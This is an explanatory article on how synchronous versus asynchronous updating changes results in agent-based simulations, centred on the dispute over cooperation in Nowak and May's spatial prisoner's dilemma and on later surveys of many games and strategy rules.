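# Synchronous and asynchronous updating in agent-based simulations, and results that depend on the choice

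## What is an update scheme, and when is a result an artifact of it?

An agent-based model is a computer model of a system made up of many separate units, such as people, animals, firms or cells, that act on one another over time. The program keeps a record for each unit, called an agent, and a rule for what that agent does next. *Introduction to agent-based modeling* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm, 2024) contrasts this with equation-based models, which may represent a whole population by its average. Its example is a well-known model of segregation in which 133 blue and 133 orange agents live on a 20-by-20 grid. An agent is content if some minimum share of its neighbours have its own colour, and discontented agents move to random empty squares. Even when the minimum is 40%, about 83% of the average agent's neighbours end up sharing its colour. Researchers build such models to find out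 what large-scale pattern follows from simple individual behaviour, usually because the mathematics is too hard to solve on paper.

A cellular automaton is similar to an agent-based model but more restricted. It is a regular arrangement of cells, each in one of a few possible states, and each cell's next state depends only on the present states of the cells around it. Fatès (2014) explains in *A guided tour of asynchronous cellular automata* that, in the original definition, all the cells update at the same moment.

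Theories about people or animals seldom specify when each individual acts or in what order, but a program must. The theory that people imitate their successful neighbours, for example, specifies only whom they imitate. Lawson and Park (2000), in *Asynchronous Time Evolution in an Artificial Society Mode*, point out that an ordinary program runs one instruction after another, so even agents who supposedly move at once must move in some sequence. They add that the programmer must also decide, for example, whether food regrows before or after the agents have moved. In the segregation model above, one discontented agent, drawn at random, moves at a time, though a mild preference for similar neighbours doesn't require this.

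An *update scheme*, or schedule, is the rule that determines when and in what order agents revise their state. In *synchronous* updating, all agents compute their next state from the same old state and change together. Updating is *asynchronous* whenever they do not all change together.

### Two agents who copy each other

The update scheme can change the result with as few as two agents. Suppose agent 1 holds the letter A, agent 2 holds B, and each follows the rule "copy the other's letter". If both read the other's letter and then change at the same time, they swap letters, and they keep swapping at every step. If they take turns and agent 1 goes first, it copies B, both hold B, and nothing changes again.

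Both versions have the same agents, rule and starting point. Yet a modeller who ran only the synchronous version might report that mutual imitation leads to endless cycling, while one who ran only the asynchronous version might report that it leads to consensus. In the asynchronous version, the order of turns also decides which letter survives, because the agent that moves first gives up its own.

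### The main schemes

In the pseudocode below, N is the number of agents, `state[i]` is agent i's current state, and `rule(i, state)` computes agent i's next state from its own state and those of its neighbours.

In a **synchronous** update, the program first computes all the new states and stores them temporarily, then overwrites the old states in a second pass.

```
for each agent i:   next[i]  = rule(i, state)
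for each agent i:   state[i] = next[i]
```

The temporary store makes the update synchronous. *Agent Scheduling in Opinion Dynamics* (Weimer, Miller and colleagues, 2019) explains that the store prevents cascades within a step. Without it, agent 2 may react to what agent 1 has just done, agent 3 to agent 2, and so on, so that one change travels down a chain of agents in a single step.

In a **fixed-order** scheme, the program draws an order once, at the start of the run, and the agents act one after another in that order throughout.

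```
order = random permutation of the agents
repeat:
    for i in order:   state[i] = rule(i, state)
```

In **random order** updating, the program reshuffles the list of agents before every pass. Each agent still acts once per pass, but the gap between its consecutive turns varies because it may act last in one pass and first in the next, or first and then last.

```
repeat:
    order = new random permutation of the agents
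    for i in order:   state[i] = rule(i, state)
```

In **random sequential** updating, the program draws one agent at a time from the whole population, with replacement, and updates only that agent. Some agents therefore act twice before others have acted at all.

```
repeat:
    i = random agent
    state[i] = rule(i, state)
```

Under **partial synchrony**, in each step every agent updates with probability α, the *synchrony rate*, and otherwise keeps its state. The agents that update all use the system's state from the start of the step.

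```
for each agent i:
    with probability α:   next[i] = rule(i, state)
    otherwise:            next[i] = state[i]
for each agent i:   state[i] = next[i]
```

With α = 1 this is the synchronous scheme, and with α near 1/N about one agent moves per step. The two copying agents swap endlessly only when α is exactly 1. When α is between 0 and 1, they reach agreement in the first step in which exactly one of them moves. This happens with probability 2α(1 − α) in each step, so the expected wait is 1/(2α(1 − α)) steps, which is 2 steps at α = 0.5 and about 50 at α = 0.99.

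Fatès warns that a very small α is not always equivalent to updating one agent at a time, because neighbours may still occasionally change together. His example is the minority rule, under which a cell takes whichever colour is rarer among itself and its four neighbours. On a white grid with a single two-by-two black block, each black cell has three black cells in its neighbourhood, including itself, and two white ones, so the rule turns it white. If all four update in the same step and no other cell does, the grid becomes entirely white. This cannot happen when cells update one at a time, because the last black cell would be the only black one in its neighbourhood and would stay black.

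Some modellers fix the number of agents that update together instead of using α. Pestelacci, Tomassini and Luthi (2008), in *Evolution of Cooperation and Coordination in a Dynamically Networked Society*, mostly update 10 randomly drawn agents out of 1,000 at a time, because they regard full synchrony and strict turn-taking as equally artificial extremes.

In an **event-driven scheme with random clocks**, each agent has its own alarm clock, and the program jumps from one alarm to the next. The waiting times follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that an alarm rings in the next instant doesn't depend on how long the agent has waited. Each clock's rings form a Poisson process, and the *update rate*, λ, is the average number of rings per unit of time.

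```
for each agent i:   alarm[i] = random waiting time with mean 1/λ[i]
repeat:
    i = agent with the earliest alarm
    t = alarm[i]
    state[i] = rule(i, state)
    alarm[i] = t + new random waiting time with mean 1/λ[i]
```

Two such clocks have zero probability of ringing at the same instant. If all agents have the same λ, each is equally likely to be next, and the scheme is nearly the same as random sequential updating with a different unit of time, as Fatès notes. If the rates differ, agent i is next with probability λ[i] divided by the sum of all the rates. If agent 1 in the copying pair updates three times as often as agent 2, it moves first in three runs out of four, so its letter survives in only one out of four.

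In *Do Artificial Ants March in Step?*, Cornforth, Green and colleagues (2002) gave each cell a regular timer, rather than a random one, with its own period and starting point. They compared this scheme with synchronous, fixed-order, random-order and random sequential updating on a row of 250 two-state cells. Under one rule, the synchronous version settled into a repeating cycle, while the version with timers showed signs of chaos. Over many rules, the fixed order always ended in a cycle or a standstill, and the two random schemes always ended in a standstill, sometimes after a very long time. These were preliminary runs on a very simple system, but they show that asynchronous schemes can behave differently from one another, so "we used asynchronous updating" is an incomplete description of a model.

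The labels are also unreliable. The algorithm that Lawson and Park call synchronous shuffles the agents at each step and lets them act one after another. Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm (2024), in *Robustness and fragility*, a chapter on testing such models, use the same kind of reshuffled order and call it asynchronous. By the definitions above, reshuffling the agents each step is random-order updating, which is asynchronous.

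### Matching one generation to another

A fair comparison between schemes has to give agents the same number of chances to change under each. *Evolutionary game theory* (Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez, 2009) uses the common convention that in one time step, or generation, each agent updates exactly once under synchronous updating and once on average under asynchronous updating.

| Scheme | One generation | Updates per agent |
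|---|---|---|
| Synchronous | 1 step | exactly 1 |
| Fixed order, random order | 1 pass through the list | exactly 1 |
| Random sequential | N single updates | 1 on average |
| Partial synchrony | 1/α steps | 1 on average |
| Random clocks, equal rates | 1/λ units of time | 1 on average |

Under random sequential updating, each agent gets one turn per generation on average, but the chance that a given agent gets none is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37% in a large population. Random clocks give the same figure. Failing to convert single updates into generations is a much more serious mistake. Roca and colleagues ran 10,000 agents for 10,000 generations. If they had counted each update as a generation, the asynchronous runs would have stopped after one real generation, and any difference from the synchronous runs might have been due only to the asynchronous runs being shorter.

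### Payoffs and strategy rules

Much of the evidence on update timing comes from the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives the reward R. If both defect, each receives the punishment P. If only one defects, the defector receives the temptation T and the cooperator receives the sucker's payoff S. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. A player then scores higher by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both score higher if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Pestelacci and colleagues add the usual condition that 2R > T + S, so that two players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. Standard values are T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

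In the *spatial prisoner's dilemma*, cooperators and defectors sit on a grid or network, play only their neighbours, add up their payoffs and then revise their strategies. How an agent chooses its next strategy, once its turn has come, is its *strategy rule*. The literature often calls this the "update rule", which invites confusion with the update scheme, but the two are separate choices and a modeller can combine any strategy rule with any scheme. Two strategy rules recur in the literature:

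- Under the *imitate-the-best rule*, an agent copies the highest scorer among itself and its neighbours.
- Under the *replicator rule*, an agent i picks one neighbour j at random. If j's payoff W_j is higher than its own payoff W_i, it copies j with probability (W_j − W_i)/Φ, where Φ is a constant large enough to keep the result at or below 1. If j did no better, agent i keeps its strategy.

These rules can behave very differently in the same position. Suppose a cooperator has three cooperating neighbours and one defecting neighbour, so that it scores 9 with the values above. The defector has two cooperators and two defectors around it and scores 12, more than any of the other three neighbours. Under imitate-the-best, the cooperator is certain to defect next time. Under the replicator rule, it has a one in four chance of comparing itself with the defector. With Φ set to 20, the largest possible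 gap between two scores, it then copies the defector with probability 3/20, so its overall chance of switching is just under 4%.

In a game, the update scheme has to set when agents update their scores as well as their strategies. In the synchronous code in *Robustness and fragility*, all agents play, then all choose their next strategy, then all switch. In the asynchronous version, each agent plays, has its co-players play again, and only then chooses and switches. If the co-players didn't play again, the agent would be comparing outdated scores, which its neighbours had earned against strategies that some players had already dropped. The chapter includes both versions because cooperation in one famous spatial prisoner's dilemma disappears under asynchronous updating.

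### Errors and artifacts

When a result disappears like that, the original program usually did not contain an error. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, define an *error* as a mismatch between what the developer thinks the model is and what it actually is. A programmer who intends synchronous updating but leaves out the temporary store has made an error, because the code now updates the agents in sequence. With the two copying agents, that error would produce instant agreement instead of an endless swap.

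Galán and colleagues distinguish core assumptions, which the developer considers important for the model's purpose, from accessory assumptions, which are there only because the program will not run without them. They define an *artefact* as a significant result that comes from an accessory assumption that the developer wrongly thought was harmless. The program does what the developer believes it does, but the developer is mistaken about which assumptions produce the result. Their example is a model on a grid of square cells whose main result disappears when the cells are hexagonal, although nobody meant the shape of the cells to matter. An update scheme often enters a model as an accessory assumption, when someone turns a verbal theory into a full specification.

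On this strict definition, an artifact stops being one once someone discovers it. A slightly looser definition is more useful for discussing results that later work has exposed. It defines an *artifact* as a simulation result produced by an assumption that the modeller regards as incidental and not as part of the theory under test. This definition favours neither kind of updating. If the theory gives no reason for agents to take turns, a pattern that appears only when they do is as much an artifact as one that appears only when they move together. If switching the update scheme changes the outcome, the theory as stated does not determine that outcome, but the change does not show which version to believe.

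Modellers may well be unaware that their results depend on the update scheme, since few discuss the choice. Weimer and colleagues classified 22 published models of how opinions spread, 15 as synchronous and 7 as asynchronous. They found the schedules largely unjustified and only minimally explained, even though a widely used reporting protocol includes them. Mudigonda, Núñez-Corrales and colleagues (2022) likewise write in *Scheduler Dependencies in Agent-Based Models* that such dependencies are known to exist but are often sidelined in practice.

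Whether an update scheme is incidental depends on the theory being modelled, so it can't be determined from the code alone. A program might move every agent once per tick of a common clock. Lawson and Park accept this for movement that follows the seasons. If all the animals of a species leave when the weather turns, then leaving together is part of what the modeller wants to study, and any crowding at the destination is a genuine consequence of the theory. If the same loop is used to model people who move house whenever it suits them, the crowding is an artifact of the clock. Lawson and Park's own model was closer to the second case. Its agents gathered food, moved and bred, and the population generally swung more widely when all of them acted in a narrow window around each tick than when each had a random clock. Lawson and Park judged the large swings to be an artifact because they considered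 it unnatural to force such agents into step. If the agents had represented a species with one breeding season a year, the common tick would have been a core assumption and the same swings would have been a genuine result.

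## Did cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma depend on a global clock?

The best-known dispute over update schemes began with *Evolutionary Games and Spatial Chaos*, a 1992 paper in *Nature* by Martin Nowak and Robert May. If every agent in a population is equally likely to meet every other, and agents copy whoever scores best, defectors in a prisoner's dilemma drive out cooperators. A common explanation of why cooperation survives is that individuals meet repeatedly and can punish those who cheated them. Nowak and May's agents had no memory, so they could not punish cheats, and each one either cooperated or defected with everyone around it. Cooperators still survived, apparently just because each agent dealt only with its neighbours. A year later, two critics reran the model with agents updating one at a time, and the cooperators died out.

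### The 1992 model

*Spatial chaos in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, the textbook chapter before *Robustness and fragility*, rebuilds the model in full. Each cell of a square grid holds one agent, whose neighbours are the eight surrounding cells (fewer at the edge of the grid). In each step, every agent plays once with each neighbour and once with itself, and totals its payoffs. Then all the agents apply the imitate-the-best rule at the same moment. Two cooperators get 1 each, a defector who meets a cooperator gets b, where b is between 1 and 2, and every other payoff is 0. So a cooperator scores one point for each cooperator in the three-by-three square centred on it, including itself, and a defector scores b points for each cooperator around it.

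Strictly speaking, this game is on the border of the prisoner's dilemma, because a cooperator does no worse against a defector than another defector would. Playing against oneself also looks odd, but *Robustness and fragility* quotes the biological justification that a cell may stand for a whole group of individuals with the same strategy. Leaving self-play out is more natural if a cell stands for one individual.

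With b = 1.85 and 90% cooperators at the start, clusters of cooperators and defectors keep growing, colliding and breaking up, and the share of cooperators hovers around 31.8%. Most other starting points lead to the same figure. The clusters keep changing in this way for any b between 1.8 and 2. A single defector in the middle of a grid of cooperators produces a long series of symmetrical patterns, which Nowak and May called kaleidoscopes.

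### How one defector spreads when everyone moves together

Working out the first few steps of that last case by hand shows why the interesting range of b is so narrow.

A lone defector surrounded by eight cooperators scores 8b, which is 14.8 when b = 1.85. Each of its neighbours touches one defector and scores 8. Cooperators further away score 9, the most a cooperator can get. All eight neighbours therefore copy the defector, forming a three-by-three block of defectors.

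The defector in the centre of this block scores 0. The four in the middle of the sides each have three cooperating neighbours and score 3b, or 5.55. The four at the corners each have five and score 5b, or 9.25, just above 9. Every cooperator that touches the block also touches one of its corners, so all sixteen defect and the block grows to five by five.

The corners of the larger block again score 9.25 and convert every cooperator that touches them. But the sides are now long enough that the defector in the middle of each side doesn't touch a corner. That defector and the defectors next to it on the same side score 5.55, while the cooperators facing it touch three defectors each and score 6. The middle defector therefore switches to cooperation. The cooperator directly opposite keeps cooperating because the cooperators behind it score 9. In the diagram, D is a defector and a dot is a cooperator.

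```
after 2 steps       after 3 steps

. . . . . . .       D D D . D D D
. D D D D D .       D D D . D D D
. D D D D D .       D D D D D D D
. D D D D D .       . . D D D . .
. D D D D D .       D D D D D D D
. D D D D D .       D D D . D D D
. . . . . . .       D D D . D D D
```

The number of defectors has grown from 1 to 9, 25 and then 41. Defectors gain ground at corners because 5b is more than 9, which requires b to be above 1.8, and lose it along flat edges because 3b is less than 6, which requires b to be below 2. This is exactly the range in which Nowak and May found their ever-changing mixture. *Spatial Games*, a textbook chapter (Nowak, 2006), uses the same reasoning to derive three regimes. Only clusters of cooperators can keep growing below the range, only clusters of defectors can above it, and both can inside it, so neither side takes over.

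### What happens when they take turns

The defectors' retreat along flat edges depends on all the defectors in a row switching at once. Suppose b = 1.85 and a long straight border separates cooperators above from defectors below. Each defector on the border scores 5.55, while its cooperating neighbors score 6. In a synchronous step, the whole row of defectors becomes cooperative, so the border moves down one cell and stays straight.

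If only one of these defectors updates, it switches to cooperation. The defectors on either side of it now have four cooperating neighbours instead of three, so their scores rise to 4b, or 7.4. The cooperators facing them score at most 7, so these two defectors no longer have any reason to switch. The new cooperator scores only 4, and the highest score among its neighbours is now a defector's 7.4, so it goes back to defecting if it updates again before anything else changes.

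Cooperators at a corner have no such protection. A cooperator that touches a corner defector still has a neighbour scoring 9.25, so it defects when its turn comes. At that moment it has at least five cooperating neighbours, so it also scores at least 9.25 and can convert others in the same way. Taking turns thus stalls the cooperators' advance but not the defectors'. It also makes the borders ragged, which creates more places where a defector sticks out among cooperators. Nowak gives the same explanation in general terms, saying that random updating disturbs the straight lines and that irregular boundaries favour defectors. This arithmetic shows that taking turns benefits defectors, but finding out how far they spread takes a simulation.

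### Huberman and Glance's objection

In *Evolutionary Games and Computer Simulations* (1993), Huberman and Glance, of Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, used a 99 by 99 grid with a single defector at the centre. Under synchronous updating, they got the same symmetrical pattern after 217 generations that Nowak and May had published. They then switched to random sequential updating, with an average of one update per agent per generation, and every agent was a defector within about a hundred generations. They reported that this always happened, and quickly, if the starting grid contained at least one defector.

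Huberman and Glance also argued more generally that real social systems seldom have a global clock that makes everyone act at once. People and animals act at different, unrelated times, and one pair may be finishing an encounter just as another begins. The atoms in a magnet have no common clock either, yet their interactions determine how the magnet behaves. Huberman and Glance accepted that seasons and biological clocks can synchronise some processes, such as reproduction. But they held that unless the modeller can show that a clock exists, a simulation should let at most one agent act at a time. They thought the same doubt applied to synchronous simulations of the origin of life and of how order emerges in evolution.

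Huberman and Glance also considered a possible defence of synchronous updating, which is that it may fairly represent agents who act at their own times but on old information. In a synchronous step, agents react to a state of the world that is out of date by the time they have all moved. To test this defence, Huberman and Glance kept the updating asynchronous but made the agents compare delayed scores. Cooperation returned, and its final level was higher with longer delays. With delays of several generations, the system also took longer to settle.

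They took this as a further reason for caution, since a model with delays has complicated dynamics of its own and does not reduce to the synchronous one. But the finding also weakens their case, because even with the payoffs they chose, agents without a global clock can sustain some cooperation if their information is old enough.

### Two replies and a second challenge

Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May replied in 1994 in *Spatial Games and the Maintenance of Cooperation*. *Prisoner's Dilemma with Semi-synchronous Updates* (Saif and Gade, 2009) summarises their reply in two points. First, in many species a phase of interaction is followed by a phase of reproduction, so discrete steps are a reasonable description. Second, cooperators also survive under asynchronous updating for some values of b, and for some values the two schemes behave alike. The schemes end in different states only when b is between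 1.8 and 2.

The second point is the stronger one, because Huberman and Glance had drawn a general conclusion from very little. They had tested only one of the values of b that Nowak and May had studied, according to Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*. The reply also had a weakness. Grilo and Correia point out in *What Makes the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game Sensitive to Asynchronism?* that the reply presented its results as pictures of the grid. A reader could see that cooperators were still there but could hardly measure how much difference the timing had made.

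Nowak's later chapter gives a good example of the reply's point. A three-by-three group of cooperators invades a world of defectors when b = 1.59, agents don't play against themselves, and one randomly chosen agent moves at a time. Nowak also concedes part of the criticism. The fractals and kaleidoscopes can't occur under random updating, because they need perfect symmetry, which random turns destroy. In principle, a random process of this kind must also end with one strategy taking over the whole grid, but in most cases Nowak expects the two to coexist for longer than the lifetime of the universe.

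The second challenge appeared in *Nature* in 1996. Arijit Mukherji, Vijay Rajan and James Slagle asked in *Robustness of Cooperation* how much disturbance the 1992 result could stand, and tried three kinds:

- With a small probability, an agent makes a mistake and picks cooperation or defection at random.
- With a small probability, an agent misses its turn and keeps its old strategy.
- After each step, every cooperator has a small probability of switching to defection of its own accord.

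The missed turns amount to partial synchrony, with a synchrony rate α a little below 1. Mukherji and colleagues found that having about 15% of agents out of step was enough to eliminate cooperation. This is more damaging than Huberman and Glance's finding, because they had compared only the two extremes. Cooperation might still have survived at intermediate levels of synchrony, which real populations may have.

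Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May (1996) replied on the next page of the journal, in *Robustness of cooperation*. They again pointed to the full range of payoffs, over which they found that cooperation persisted even with a good deal of noise. They also objected to the third disturbance because it turns cooperators into defectors but never the reverse. Saif and Gade (2009), in *Dynamic Phase Transition in Prisoner's Dilemma on a Lattice with Stochastic Modifications*, quote the reply's remark that the disturbance was "well chosen for attempting to eliminate cooperators".

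Mukherji and colleagues had tested spontaneous defection on a 100-by-100 grid for 500 generations, starting from 90% cooperators, and found that cooperation fell quickly as spontaneous defection became more common. Saif and Gade used larger grids and much longer runs, with b = 1.05, and found that cooperators died out only when the probability of spontaneous defection exceeded about 27% per step. This supports the reply, because cooperation that survives a one-sided disturbance of that size is not fragile. However, 1.05 is a very low temptation to defect, far below the range in which the dispute began.

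### How exact does the clock have to be?

Saif and Gade studied semi-synchronous updates at b = 1.83, which lies in that range. They kept Nowak and May's rules, including self-play, and varied the synchrony rate α. They started with 70% cooperators and checked that other starting mixtures led to the same final state.

For most values of α, the grid collapsed into universal defection about as fast as it did when agents moved one at a time. Just below a threshold, the mixture of cooperators and defectors lasted for a very long time before it collapsed, and above the threshold it persisted. The threshold was about 0.905 on a grid of 60 by 60 cells, and Saif and Gade estimated it at 0.868 for a very large grid. The estimate for a very large grid means that cooperation fails once roughly 13% of agents miss each step, close to the earlier figure of about 15%.

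As α falls past the threshold, the long-run share of cooperators drops suddenly from a substantial level to zero. A modeller who tried only α = 1 and α = 0.95 would find cooperators in both cases and might conclude that the timing hardly matters.

Saif and Gade also tested whether the chaos disappears along with the cooperators. They copied a grid that had settled into its long-run state, changed a few cells at the centre of the copy, and ran both grids with identical random draws, so that the same agents updated at the same times. When α was well above the threshold, the difference between the grids spread until it affected a fixed share of the cells. When α was below a value very close to the threshold, the difference died out. The unpredictable patterns and the cooperation therefore depend on nearly the same degree of synchrony.

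Their map of outcomes for all values of the synchrony rate α and of b between 1 and 2 is the most useful result for judging the dispute. When b is between 1.8 and 2, whether cooperators survive depends on α. For each lower value of b, they survive either at every α or at none.

### Four small changes at two temptations

The textbook by Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Sandholm tests timing as one of several assumptions. *Robustness and fragility* starts with the model at b = 1.85, on an 81-by-81 grid with 90% cooperators at the start, and makes four changes, one at a time. Its asynchronous version uses random-order updating, not the random sequential scheme of 1993. The last row of the table is for a run at b = 1.3 with all four changes and only 25% cooperators at the start.

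| Version of the model | Long-run share of cooperators |
|---|---|
| b = 1.85, no changes | about 32% |
| Random choice of strategy 4% of the time | about 15% |
| Random choice of strategy 5% of the time | about 3% |
| No self-play | none, apart from a few leftover clusters |
| Payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection | none, apart from a few leftover clusters |
| Random-order updating | none |
| b = 1.3, all four changes together (5% random choice) | above 50% |

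The 3% in the third row is negligible, because random choices alone account for 2.5 percentage points of it. The remaining clusters of cooperators happened to be there at the start, and a little noise removes them.

So the result at b = 1.85 was sensitive to almost everything, not just timing. In the block arithmetic, both of the conditions behind the mixture hold by small margins. Defectors advance at corners because 9.25 is more than 9, and they retreat along flat edges because 5.55 is less than 6. Without self-play, a cooperator facing a flat edge loses the point it earned from itself and scores 5, too little to convert a defector with 5.55. If mutual defection pays 0.1, a defector on a flat edge collects it from five neighbours and from itself, which raises its score to 6.15, above the cooperator's 6. In both cases defectors stop losing ground along flat edges but keep gaining it at corners.

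Dropping self-play moves the favourable range of b to between 1.6 and about 1.67, because the corner condition becomes 5b > 8 and the edge condition 3b < 5. Nowak's synchronous runs without self-play, at b = 1.65, show the same constantly changing mix of cooperators and defectors, with about 30% cooperators. By the same arithmetic, a payoff of 0.1 for mutual defection should move the range to between 1.72 and 1.8. Asynchronous updating is more destructive, because retuning b can bring back cooperators but not the symmetrical patterns. Random turns break the symmetry at every value of b.

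Cooperation is more robust at b = 1.3 because a defector needs more cooperating neighbours to do well. In the original model, at b = 1.85, a defector with five cooperating neighbours outscores every cooperator on the grid, and a defector at any corner of a block of defectors has five. In the version with b = 1.3 and all four changes, a defector with six cooperating neighbours only equals the highest possible cooperator score of 8, so it needs seven to be sure of spreading. Defectors on a ragged border often touch five cooperators but rarely seven, so the disorder created by asynchronous updating disrupts cooperation much less.

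On this evidence, Huberman and Glance were right that the 1992 patterns, and the constant share of about 32% cooperators, required nearly all players to update at the same time. By the definition used here, those findings are artifacts, unless the population being modelled has something like a breeding season. Huberman and Glance were wrong to suggest that defection generally takes over without a global clock. Nowak, Bonhoeffer and May were right that local interaction can sustain cooperation without one, though in a different range from the one that made the original paper famous.

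Short accounts tend to omit this distinction. *On Long-Term Species Coexistence in Five-Species Evolutionary Spatial Cyclic Games* (2024), for example, describes the fractal patterns as simple artefacts of synchronous updating and reports that asynchronous updating quickly turned every cell into a defector. Both statements are true of the 1993 experiment, but a reader who knew only this version would probably conclude that cooperation in the spatial prisoner's dilemma was only ever the result of a programming choice.

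Duffy and Janssen (2016), in *The Spread of Cooperative Strategies on Grids with Random Asynchronous Updating*, proved mathematically that this conclusion is false for low temptations, with b between 1 and 4/3. In their model, each agent on a grid has four neighbours, does not play itself and imitates the best scorer. In each round, the agents that would switch strategy take their turns in random order, and the scores change after every move.

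In the proof, every defector has at least one defecting neighbour after the first round, so it can exploit at most three cooperators and scores at most 3b, which is less than 4. A cooperator with four cooperating neighbours scores 4, the highest score possible from then on, so neither it nor its neighbours ever have a reason to defect, whatever the order of turns. Defectors who start inside a square can therefore never spread more than two cells beyond it in any direction. A single defector among cooperators took over the entire grid in Huberman and Glance's experiment, but here it converts one neighbour and then stops.

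The order of updates still matters for small groups. Suppose three cooperators form an L and every other agent defects. Four agents would switch strategy if updated next: the two cooperators at the ends of the L, and the two defectors that touch only the cooperator at its corner. If one of these defectors updates first, the corner cooperator's score rises to 3, the two at the ends keep cooperating, and the group grows into a stable cross of five. If one of the end cooperators updates first, it defects and the group dies out. Each outcome has a probability of one half.

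## Does asynchronous updating usually reduce cooperation?

The dispute over Nowak and May's model involved one strategy rule and a narrow range of payoffs, so it could not show whether asynchronous updating generally reduces cooperation. Later researchers compared synchronous and asynchronous updating in many more games, strategy rules and networks. The update scheme made little difference in most of the games they tried. In the rest, asynchronous updating could raise or lower cooperation, depending largely on the strategy rule.

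### A survey of 1,681 games

Roca and colleagues put a large family of two-player games on a single map by fixing R at 1 and P at 0, then varying T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1. The map contains four games, and the last column of the table gives each game's outcome under the replicator rule in a large population where everyone plays everyone else.

| Game | T | S | Outcome without a network |
|---|---|---|---|
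| Harmony | below 1 | above 0 | everyone cooperates |
| Stag hunt | below 1 | below 0 | everyone cooperates or everyone defects, depending on the starting mix |
| Snowdrift | above 1 | above 0 | cooperators and defectors coexist |
| Prisoner's dilemma | above 1 | below 0 | everyone defects |

The best move in a stag hunt is to do what the other player does, while in the snowdrift game it is to do the opposite. The snowdrift game is named after two drivers stuck at the same snowdrift. Each would prefer that the other do the shovelling, but would rather shovel alone than stay stuck.

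Roca and colleagues compared the two update schemes on a grid of 10,000 agents, each with eight neighbours. Half of the agents cooperated at the start. The researchers sampled T and S in steps of 0.05, which gives 41 × 41 games, and ran each game 100 times. Agents had the same number of turns under both schemes and always compared up-to-date scores.

They ran this comparison for four strategy rules. The first was the replicator rule, and the second was a variant in which an agent checks all its neighbours at once, which makes it more likely to switch strategies. The third was imitate-the-best. Under the fourth, which they call the Moran rule, an agent chooses among its neighbours' strategies and its own with probability proportional to payoff, so it sometimes copies a neighbour that did worse.

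Under the replicator rule and its variant, the synchronous and asynchronous maps were nearly identical. In sample runs of the stag hunt and the snowdrift game under the replicator rule, cooperation even followed the same path over time with both kinds of updating. Some differences appeared under the Moran rule. Under imitate-the-best the maps were again similar, and the only important difference was in snowdrift games with S below about 0.3 and T above 5/3.

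The scores along a long straight border between cooperators and defectors suggest why the differences occur there. A cooperator on the border has five cooperating and three defecting neighbours, so it scores 5 + 3S. The defector facing it scores 3T. The scores are equal when T = S + 5/3, a line that crosses the sensitive region almost from corner to corner, from S = 0, T = 5/3 to S = 1/3, T = 2. So under imitate-the-best, timing matters most where neither side has a clear advantage along a flat border, as was the case at b = 1.85 in Nowak and May's model. Roca and colleagues place Huberman and Glance's game in this region. The match is only approximate, because agents in Nowak and May's 1992 model also played themselves.

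Roca and colleagues concluded that an influence of asynchronous updating is "the exception rather than the rule". The evidence for this is stronger in some games than in others. In the prisoner's dilemma under the replicator rule, a grid hardly helps cooperation, and almost everyone defects under either updating scheme. The match between schemes is weak evidence there, because asynchronous updating had almost no cooperation to reduce. The match in the stag hunt and the snowdrift game is more informative, because plenty of cooperation survives in those games and the two schemes could have produced different amounts of it.

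The sensitive region is a small part of the map but is overrepresented in the literature. Nowak and May's model and its critics' reruns all have S = 0, which is the boundary between the snowdrift game and the prisoner's dilemma and one edge of the sensitive region. Someone who reads mainly about those models will see sensitive results far more often than someone who picks games from the map at random.

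An earlier survey, Hauert's *Effects of Space in 2×2 Games* (2002), reached a similar conclusion. It let both S and T range from −5 to 5 and found surprisingly little difference between the schemes, although asynchronous updating tended to lower cooperation slightly and to smooth out abrupt changes between neighbouring games. Hauert gave his populations of 51 by 51 agents only 24 generations to settle, then averaged the next 24. He kept the runs short so that no strategy could spread across the whole grid, because the grid's limited size might then have affected the outcome. Roca and colleagues object that populations of this size need well over 1,000 generations to settle, especially near the border between full cooperation and full defection. Hauert's runs would have missed a difference that built up slowly, so the later survey is much better evidence.

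### When taking turns helps

Both surveys compared only the two extremes, full synchrony and one agent at a time. Grilo and Correia, in *The Influence of Asynchronous Dynamics in the Spatial Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, also tried the levels in between. They varied the synchrony rate α from 0.1 to 1 and the temptation b from 1 to 2, both in steps of 0.1. The other payoffs were R = 1 and S = P = 0, and agents did not play themselves.

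The population had 2,500 agents, half of them cooperators at the start. Some runs used a regular grid with eight neighbours per agent, and others used the same grid with some or all of its links replaced by random ones. Still others used networks in which a few agents had very many links and most had few. Grilo and Correia let each run go for 900 generations, then averaged the share of cooperators over the next 100. They ran every combination of settings 30 times.

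Their strategy rule has an adjustable noise level, K. In the formula, G is an agent's average payoff per game, and "everyone" means the agent revising its strategy, together with all its neighbours.

```
P(cooperate next) =  sum of G^(1/K) over the cooperators
                     -----------------------------------
                     sum of G^(1/K) over everyone
```

Suppose five of the nine agents in a neighbourhood cooperate and average 0.6 each per game, while the other four defect and average 0.9 each. With K = 1, the probability of cooperating next is 3/(3 + 3.6), or about 45%, even though every defector earns more than every cooperator. With K = 0.1, the probability is about 2%. It falls to zero as K approaches 0, and the rule becomes imitate-the-best.

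In the large majority of settings, cooperation rose as α fell. Asynchronous updating reduced cooperation only when K was so small that agents almost always copied the best scorer. Asynchrony increased cooperation more when the rule was noisier. In many cases there were no cooperators at α = 1, and they appeared only when α fell below a threshold, often very close to 1. Saif and Gade found the opposite for imitate-the-best at b = 1.83, where cooperators survived only if α stayed above a threshold.

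A 2007 study by Newth and Cornforth seems to contradict Grilo and Correia's finding, but the two studies agree where they overlap. Grilo and Correia report that Newth and Cornforth tried several asynchronous schemes in a similar setting and found that synchronous updating supported more cooperators than any of them. The studies reach different conclusions only because Newth and Cornforth tested a single strategy rule, imitate-the-best. That rule is at the one end of the noise scale where Grilo and Correia also found that asynchrony reduces cooperation.

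Grilo and Correia argue that noisy imitation is more realistic because real agents misjudge one another and make mistakes. This is a reasonable objection to treating imitate-the-best as the standard, but it doesn't show that asynchrony helps cooperation in real populations. The replicator rule is also random, yet timing hardly matters under it, so whether noise makes a model sensitive to timing depends on the kind of mistakes agents make.

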